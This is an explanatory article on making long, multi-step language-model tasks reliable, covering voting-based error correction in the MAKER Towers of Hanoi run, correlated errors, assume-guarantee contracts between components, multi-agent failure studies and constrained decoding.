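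The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. Smaller models did worse after a long record than at the start, even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record. They call this self-conditioning. A model is trained to continue text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 correct turns, but planted errors still made them worse. Models trained to reason before answering didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the other models, deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning.

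An agent can have a low success rate on long tasks even if later steps are no harder, because every step is another chance to fail. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes each of four repairs with 80% success. Compounding alone predicts 41% success on all four, so only a lower rate needs another explanation. The paper also cites the ChainSWE benchmark, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. A fresh conversation therefore doesn't help much if the earlier mistakes are still in the files.

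### What a small step offers a tester

When a single call processes all 1,000 transactions, a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible ledgers and can't tell from a wrong final balance where the mistake happened. If each call instead adds one transaction to one balance, its input is just two numbers, so the tester can generate thousands of test pairs and calculate the right answers with ordinary code. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% per step takes 3,000 runs without an error, which cost about as much as processing three full ledgers.

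The tester can also start at any step without running the earlier ones. Step 800 depends only on what the software passes to it, so an odd remark in transaction 12 can affect it only by changing the balance. Small steps also take little compute to repeat, which makes voting practical.

### One step per call, decided by votes

Meyerson and colleagues, at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the pile to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

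In MAKER, each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call.

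Several calls answer the same step independently, and the software keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose that the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer, with probability 1 − *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so

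P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

For *s* steps, the probability of no errors at all is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*</sup>.

These are the results for a million steps with a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Expected wrong decisions | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
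| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

MAKER also discards badly formatted or very long answers before counting votes, and requests new ones. Developers often write code to repair bad formatting, but Meyerson and colleagues suspected that when a model produces such answers, its reasoning has already gone wrong.

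### Why the cost depends on the size of the steps

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* and reduces it by one with probability 1 − *p*, so the lead grows by 2*p* − 1 per vote on average. A decision therefore takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, or 4.1 when *k* is 4 and *p* is 0.99. A task of *s* steps takes *s* times as many, and because the required *k* grows with the logarithm of *s*, the total number of votes grows as *s* ln *s*. With *p* = 0.99 and a target of 95% for the whole task, going from a thousand steps to a million raises *k* from 3 to 4, so the task takes about 1,300 times as many votes.

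The cost grows much faster if each call handles *m* steps. A call is then right only if all *m* steps are right, which happens with probability *p<sup>m</sup>*. There are also many ways to be wrong, so few answers match each other exactly and the software needs more calls to get enough matching votes. With *c* for the cost of generating one step, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total as

*c s k* / (*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(2*p* − 1)).

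At *p* = 0.99 and with *k* unchanged, ten steps per call cost 9% more than one step per call. Compared with that same one-step baseline, a hundred steps per call cost 2.7 times as much, and a thousand cost about 23,000 times as much.

The penalty is therefore small until a call contains enough steps to make an error likely. The formula also leaves out the cost of rereading the instructions in every call, so a few steps per call could be cheaper in practice than one. But it assumes that *p* doesn't fall as a call gets longer, and the experiments by Sinha and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

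### Twenty disks without an error

With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Before attempting it, Meyerson and colleagues measured different models' error rates on a random sample of single steps, then used their formulas to estimate the cost of the full run. Small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Error rates also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, presumably because each call included only one position. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and set *k* to 3, which they estimated was enough for a 95% chance of success.

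MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. The first three rounds of voting settled most steps, and after that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. The researchers found that a simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

The formulas assume that errors on the same step are independent. Before the full run, the researchers had the model answer the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This was encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule it was still compatible with about 300 such double errors in the full puzzle.

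The full run was a stronger test of whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. With a high length limit and a program that repaired bad formatting, both were wrong on many more. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But discarding long and badly formatted answers removed many of the shared errors, which voting can't easily correct. The stricter program that discarded badly formatted answers also rejected positions in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, so it checked some of the content as well as the format.

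Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt lists each pile from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a pile, for the top disk. It then put disk 13 on that pile, although disk 2 was on top. Some of these answers wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. When the researchers drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing. They found no apparent reason why this step was so much harder than the others.

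### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose that on one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer wins 40% of the time with *k* = 1, 23% with *k* = 3, and only 2% with *k* = 10. A larger majority then makes the tester more confident in a wrong answer.

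A single step like this is enough to ruin a million-step task. If the model were perfect on every other step, its average error rate would be less than one in a million, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would miss the bad step 99% of the time. So the average accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues use to choose *k* can't show whether voting will work.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a single row must change sides. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy, and each call made one move. With 11 checkers of each colour, which takes 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 14% of attempts without voting and 76% with a required lead of three votes. With 12 of each colour and 168 moves, voting raised its success rate only from 0 to 16%. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong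 more than half the time. It often dropped a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The Hanoi puzzle avoids this problem because every disk has its own number.

Their remedy gives the model a little more context on disputed steps. If several single-step answers agree, the software accepts them. If they don't, it prompts the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed step. With 12 checkers of each colour, this raised success to 56% but used about 4.4 times as many tokens as plain voting, so the smallest possible step is not always best. The remedy can fail when all the single-step answers make the same mistake, because the software accepts that answer without requesting the longer sequences.

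Language models often repeat their mistakes in other tasks too. When models predicted how individual people would vote, in an experiment described in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of people. Using five runs instead of one made no clear difference to the errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates how many independent votes *N* correlated attempts are worth:

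*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors more independent. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy didn't work on competition mathematics. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps of their puzzle, which suggests that a mixed group would do better. But on questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right,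 less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### A puzzle that a short program can solve

MAKER's result is more impressive as a test of error correction than as a solution to the puzzle. A few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks at almost no cost. Pushkin and Abbé cite a finding that models that fail to list all the moves can still write a program that lists them. A tester would prefer the program because it is short enough to read.

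Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to study whether a model can carry out a very long task, not to solve the puzzle itself. The puzzle has a known right answer at every step, and they could adjust its length. They supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one, and they note that it's the strategy models most often suggest themselves. In response to the objection that real tasks can usually tolerate a few errors, they argue that requiring perfection exposes rare errors that researchers would otherwise overlook, and that some safety-critical work requires perfection.

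This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show how widely the method applies. Voting is most useful for steps that ordinary code can't do, such as working out from a customer's message when they bought a kettle. But good answers to such steps may be worded differently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can make mistakes too. They also say it's an open question whether there are important tasks that can't be divided into small enough steps.

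In a first attempt to let models split up a task themselves, the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini to multiply large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. The researchers didn't give it the steps in advance, but multiplication has a well-known procedure and exact answers.

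### Dividing less regular work

For office work, it's often unclear what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two had external effects, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Counting actions can also overstate a task's length, because an agent that keeps failing and retrying may take 80 operations to do a task that needs 20. A developer with a limited budget could reserve extra votes for the few actions that are hard to undo.

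Splitting can also cause errors, since each new call receives only what the previous one passed on. In the Hanoi puzzle, a position and the previous move are enough, but a summary of half-finished work may leave out something important. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the harm done by a growing conversation. In an illustration with made-up but plausible numbers, a model reconciling a ledger has an error rate of about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. Splitting is worthwhile once the errors it avoids outweigh those caused by incomplete summaries.

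They then tested the idea on a real model, gpt-oss-20b, with a ledger task in which some steps depended on much earlier ones. They measured how quickly errors rose in a single conversation and how much each handover reduced the chance of success. From these figures, they predicted that a chain of calls handling five steps each would succeed more often than a single conversation on ledgers with more than about ten steps. It did at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test ledgers short enough for the single conversation to do better, so the predicted crossing point is unconfirmed.

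Results also depend on who designs the steps. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which GPT-5's score on a task with a lot of context rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert divided the task, while systems that divided it automatically failed. In the same study, asking one model several times and taking a vote beat six of these automatic systems on almost every task, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

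Dividing a task into more steps isn't always better, even when the rules are clear. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) split the job of working out cross-border sales tax among one to five workers, and also gave the whole job to a single agent. An ordinary program supplied the right answers. The single agent was not better on every measure, but Santos's rule of thumb from this pilot was to divide the work once, near the middle of the chain of dependent decisions, which gives two workers instead of five.

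### How far single models get

Newer models can complete much longer tasks without splitting them into steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 per step. A model with that error rate would have practically no chance of completing a million steps unaided. It would succeed 99% of the time if each call handled one step and an answer needed a two-vote lead to be accepted.

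The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of realistic tasks by how long they would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's report on these results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warns that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

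In these tasks, unlike in the Hanoi run, an agent can often notice a mistake and repair it. A long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent made no errors along the way, nor does it imply high reliability. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and is equally likely to fail in any hour of work. The compounding formula then gives 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

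Recent models still have trouble with long chains. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as much at 13 steps as they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, so the result depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. The benchmark doesn't compare the drop with what single-step error rates would predict, so it may be the ordinary compounding of errors.

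Longer time horizons and voting haven't solved tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Voting can't select a good proposal if the model hasn't produced one.

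## Whether tested parts add up to a tested system

In the Towers of Hanoi run, every call did the same kind of job, and the position it received contained everything it needed. Most systems combine parts that do different jobs. The shop's refund assistant might have a reader that extracts facts from the customer's message, a lookup that finds the shop's rule and a calculator that works out the amount. All three can pass all their own tests and the assistant can still pay the wrong refund. Engineers need to know how the parts affect each other before they can conclude anything about the whole from tests of the parts.

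### Parts that interact weakly

In hierarchical decomposition, the designer divides the goal of the whole system into parts and writes down each part's interface, meaning what it receives and what it must return. If a part is still too complicated to test alone, the designer divides it again. *Agent Design Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, gives the example of a trip abroad. The trip is divided into tasks such as booking tickets and getting to the airport, and these are divided further until each task is as simple as taking one step or sending one web request.

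*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much effort testing parts separately can save. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so finding the combination by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. Testing a system's parts separately saves effort in the same way, but only if the correctness of each part doesn't depend on the others.

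Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions between its parts are weak compared with interactions within them. His example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The building is nearly decomposable if, for a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room but very slowly between any cubicles in different rooms. Over a few hours, each room then settles to its own temperature almost independently of the others. Over several days, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

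A tester can check one part of a system without examining the others if the values that cross its interface capture everything about them that matters. Simon points out that very few conceivable systems have this property, though many natural systems and organisations do. Trained networks often lack it, since one weight can affect many unrelated answers, so a designer who uses them has to separate the parts deliberately. A single prompt that asks a model to read the message, find the rule and calculate the refund doesn't separate these steps. Splitting the work into three calls that exchange only a few named values does, provided that one call can't affect another in any other way.

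### Contracts between parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to check whether such parts fit together. Each part gets a contract, which states what the part assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output when the assumption holds. Suppose that part A guarantees *G* whenever its input satisfies *H*, and that part B, which supplies this input, guarantees *H*. Then the whole guarantees *G*:

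(A satisfies *H* → *G*) and (B satisfies *H*) ⇒ (A and B together satisfy *G*).

The refund assistant could have these contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The message is about one order in the shop's records | The right item, price and number of days since purchase |
| Lookup | The right item | The right cut-off days |
| Calculator | The right price, days and cut-offs | The right refund |

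The reader guarantees everything the lookup assumes, and the reader and lookup together guarantee everything the calculator assumes. The assistant should therefore pay the right refund for any message about a single order. A tester can check the reader on labelled messages, the lookup against the shop's list of rules, and the calculator with a few tests of boundary cases. If the shop replaces the model in the reader, it only has to retest the reader, as long as the contract stays the same.

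### A message that every part handles correctly

Suppose the shop also gives a full refund for up to a year on anything that never worked. A customer who paid €40 for a kettle 45 days ago writes that it has never worked. The reader correctly returns "kettle, €40, 45 days", and the lookup correctly returns the cut-offs for kettles, 30 and 60 days. The calculator applies them correctly and pays €20, but the shop owes the customer €40.

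The message contained the decisive fact, but the interface had no field for it. The word "right" in the contracts obscured the gap. The lookup guarantees the usual cut-offs for this kind of item, while the calculator assumes the cut-offs that apply to this purchase. A designer who wrote out both statements in full could see, without running anything, that the first doesn't imply the second. A single test of the whole assistant on a faulty item would reveal the problem, but more tests of the individual parts would not, because each part does what its own test requires.

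A better model in place of the calculator would not help either. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for this. Let *Ω*(*x*) be what a part observes in situation *x*, and *C*(*x*) the set of actions that are valid there. The part can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation *y*,

⋂<sub>*x*: *Ω*(*x*) = *y*</sub> *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅,

meaning that all the situations behind the same observation share at least one valid action. A faulty kettle and an unwanted one look identical to the calculator, but one customer is owed €40 and the other €20. If *k* situations look alike and need different actions, the best that guessing can guarantee is a 1/*k* chance of being right.

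Heng tested this on tasks in which three teams had changed, reverted and reapplied a shared setting, and a language model had to work out its current state. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event, but between 12 and 17 when that event was hidden, which is about what guessing would give. Adding more reasoning, reviewers or majority votes made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40.

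Parts can also affect each other without exchanging anything. If the shop limits refunds to €500 a day, two assistants can each approve €300 on the same day and exceed the limit, even though both meet their contracts. In another of Heng's tests, a team of three agents was allowed 20 commands in total and exceeded that limit in all five runs. When the agents could see the running count, they still exceeded it in four of five runs. This stopped when the software around the agents refused the 21st command. Five runs are few, but the cause is clear enough, since no agent was responsible for the total.

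Checking the parts in pairs can miss faults too. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches. Suppose the conversion between millimetres and inches uses a factor of 25 instead of 25.4. Converting millimetres to inches and back still gives the original number, so the pair looks consistent. But converting 1 metre to millimetres, then to inches, then back to metres gives 1.016 metres.

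### Contracts for parts that learned their behaviour

Engineers used contracts for systems containing neural networks before language-model agents became common. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) illustrates the method with a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. A network classifies the camera image, and the brakes act on its output. The contract for the brakes and vehicle requires the speed to reach zero within three seconds if the network classifies the light as red. Engineers can check this contract with established tools.

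The matching contract for the network would be that it reports red whenever the light is red. Nobody can write this down for every possible image, because there is no formal definition of a picture of a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore give the network a contract only for certain regions. They group training examples that lie close together and have the same label, then try to prove that the network gives this label to every input near the centre *c* of the group:

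|*x* − *c*| < *r* ⇒ label(*x*) = label(*c*).

They tried this step on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which has only five input variables. Starting from 2.7 million examples with known answers, they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these, the network always gives the expected answer, and in the other 52 it never gives certain wrong ones.

The guarantee for the car holds only for images inside a proved region, so the car also needs a guard that detects other images and responds safely. The guarantee also assumes that all the images in a region show the same colour of light, which the proof can't establish.

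Păsăreanu and colleagues think the main difficulty of the method is finding suitable assumptions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) deals with this step, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes a probabilistic approach.

Probabilities are hard to avoid for the refund assistant, since tests can show only that its reader usually meets its contract. If the contracts fit together, the assistant can be wrong only when at least one part breaks its contract. With *a*, *b* and *c* for the failure rates of the three parts,

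P(wrong refund) ≤ *a* + *b* + *c*,

even if the failures are correlated. Suppose the lookup is a language model too, and that it and the reader each pass 300 random tests. Each then fails less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. If the calculator is correct code, the assistant fails on less than 2% of messages, with at least 90% confidence. This holds only if the tests resembled what each part receives in use. A lookup that passed its tests on tidy product names may fail on the names that the reader actually produces.

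Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply contracts to the tool calls of language-model agents. One example contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If a refund is too high because the service supplied a wrong limit, the service is at fault under the contract, not the agent. The method also checks a set of contracts for conflicts. Xiao and colleagues call it only a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents.

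Writing such contracts is hard to automate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the original meaning.

### How teams of agents fail

Many developers divide work among several language-model agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, which send each other text. Free text can hold any fact, including the kettle's defect, but nothing ensures that the sender mentions it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends messages with fixed fields, because software can then check that they are complete. A complete message can still be wrong, as *Maat* (2026) points out. If one agent invents a discount, the next may treat it as a fact and write a coherent invoice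 based on it.

Sometimes the code between the agents loses the information. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a bug report about one agent handing a task to another. The software added the user's message to the history only after the handover, so the second agent never received the task.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven agent frameworks to find out which failures are common. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Faults in system specification and design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of results 23.5%. In one case, an agent failed to pass on a fact that another needed to log in to a phone account. Two changes to a system's design raised its success rate by 9.4 and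 15.6 percentage points, so some of the failures came from how developers had arranged the agents rather than from the models.

The models in these records date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The proportion of failures of each type also varies between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) found that dividing the task wrongly caused 34% of the failures in one system and none in two others. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub had no counterpart among the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds types of failure that occur only when agents work for different people and keep information private. Testers can use these lists for test ideas, but a system that avoids every failure on them isn't necessarily reliable.

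Huo and colleagues therefore emphasise end-to-end tests, which run the whole system from the user's request to the final effects. These tests can find a missing field or a lost message, but they need a realistic copy of the environment, an oracle for the final result and repeated runs, which are the difficulties that testing small parts was meant to avoid.

### When a team does better than one agent

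A list of failures doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the software joined their results without checking them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both. With up to nine models and six benchmarks, this made 260 combinations. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

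| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). The extreme results fit Simon's condition. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations, with little need to talk before a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a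 third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the number of tokens used, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how often teams failed. Across all the benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54% and single agents 53%. Error amplification didn't significantly predict success once the analysis included the other coordination measures.

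The study's suggested rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and command-line tasks, though each combination used only 20 tasks. Office tasks were an exception, since debating teams did slightly better than a single agent even though the single agent already solved a high share of them. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Models newer than the strongest in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) solve more tasks alone, so if the rule holds, fewer tasks now benefit from a team.

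Larger teams also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in web development, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent. Beyond that size, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose.

### Whether hard thinking can be divided

Financial analysis divides well because its sources are separate. Researchers disagree about whether people can divide harder intellectual work in the same way. The optimistic view is the factored cognition hypothesis, which the research organisation Ought set out in 2018. *Task Decomposition*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, describes the idea as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. For example, the question of how to do the most good with $100,000 would become a tree of questions, each simple enough to answer and check alone. If the hypothesis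 is true, people could check judgements too complicated to assess as a whole.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to summarising books. A fixed program cut each book into chunks, and a model trained on human examples and comparisons summarised them. The program then joined the summaries and had the model summarise those, repeating until one summary covered the whole book. A person could check each small summary against the text it came from without reading the rest of the book.

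Critics object that some judgements need the whole context. Suppose a detective novel mentions in chapter 2 that the gardener is left-handed, and in chapter 20 this identifies the murderer. Someone summarising only chapter 2 has no reason to keep the detail. Each summary can be a good summary of its chapter, and the book summary built from them still can't explain how the detective solved the case. The broken kettle example has the same problem, but here nobody can list in advance which facts the interface should include.

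Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the objection a mathematical form. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from, so an ideal reasoner with the whole text does at least as well as one with only the messages.

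They then tested models on questions that require combining several facts, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. The margin was sometimes small, as with 500 tokens, where the single agent averaged 39% and the best kind of team 38%.

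The inequality describes an ideal reasoner, but real models often lose track of facts in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team can then do better. This fits the earlier experiments, where splitting a long ledger reduced errors. Being able to check the steps is another reason to divide a task. A shop might accept slightly worse answers from a chain of small steps if its staff can check each one and find the one that failed.

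Designers can also improve an interface as they discover what it lacks. Heng describes a procedure that starts with a few fields, looks for two cases that match on all of them but need different actions, and adds a field that distinguishes the two. For the refund assistant, comparing the faulty kettle with the unwanted one would add a field for whether the item ever worked. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fields can take impractically long, but this procedure finds a sufficient set if one exists. In Heng's experiment, it cost 28% as much as sharing every field. The procedure depends on knowing which actions are valid in each case. The shop's rule specifies them for refunds, but no such rule exists for summarising a novel, so a missing detail may go unnoticed until someone who has read the whole book points it out.

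## Putting ordinary code around the model or in its place

For refunds, unlike novels, the shop can list the facts that matter: when the customer bought the item, what they paid and whether it ever worked. The model can then fill in these facts, and ordinary code can decide the refund. Testers can check that code as thoroughly as the original refund program. Engineers can restrict what the model writes, restrict which actions its output can trigger, or have it write a program that then runs without it.

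### Blocking tokens that break the format

Suppose the refund assistant should turn each message into a record with three fields:

```
{"date":"2026-04-07","price":40,"worked":false}
```

A prompt can specify this format, but the model may still add a greeting or write "€40". Constrained decoding makes such outputs impossible. The developer describes the permitted format in a schema. Here, the date is four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, the price is a whole number of up to four digits, and `worked` is either true or false.

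Software turns the schema into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads characters. Right after `"price":`, the automaton accepts only a digit. After one digit it accepts another digit or a comma, and after four digits it accepts only a comma.

Before the model chooses a token, the software checks which tokens the automaton could read from its current state. After `"price":`, the automaton could read "40" but not "€" or "forty". In a step called masking, the software sets the logits of all blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero, and the remaining tokens share the probability. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that masking works with any model that generates text token by token, but only if the software has access to the probabilities. Customers of a closed model therefore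 depend on the masking its provider offers.

Nested formats need more than a fixed set of states, because the software has to remember which brackets are still open. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engine called XGrammar uses a stack for this. To save time, XGrammar works out in advance which tokens each state always accepts or always rejects, so while the model runs it checks only the few tokens that depend on the stack.

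The mask guarantees the format but not the content. A record with the date 2026-02-31 and a price of €9,999 would pass. The mask can also hide uncertainty. Suppose the model is filling in `worked` and gives "false" a probability of 50%, "unknown" 30% and "true" 20%. The mask removes "unknown", so "false" rises to 71% and "true" to 29%. The record then contains a definite answer where the model might have answered "unknown". The developer can prevent this by adding "unknown" to the schema.

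### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking also changes how likely the model is to give each valid answer. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed this with a toy format that permits 00000 and any string of five binary digits that starts with 1. They asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time without the mask but only 30% of the time with it. The mask allowed either digit at the start, and the model chose 0 about half the time, after which the mask forced it to write 00000.

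The refund record has a similar problem. If the model is about to write "7 April 2026", the mask accepts the 7 because a year can start with any digit, and the model then has to complete a year in the 7000s.

To keep the model's own preferences among the valid answers, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to complete a valid answer. With *p* for the model's probability of a token and *c* for this chance,

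P(token) ∝ *p*(token) × *c*(token).

Masking treats *c* as 1 whenever at least one valid ending exists. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the toy format for a model that picks every digit at random. After a 0, only one of the 16 possible endings is valid, so *c* is 1/16. After a 1, all 16 are valid, so *c* is 1. The probability that the first digit is 0 should therefore be 1/17, but masking raises it to 1/2.

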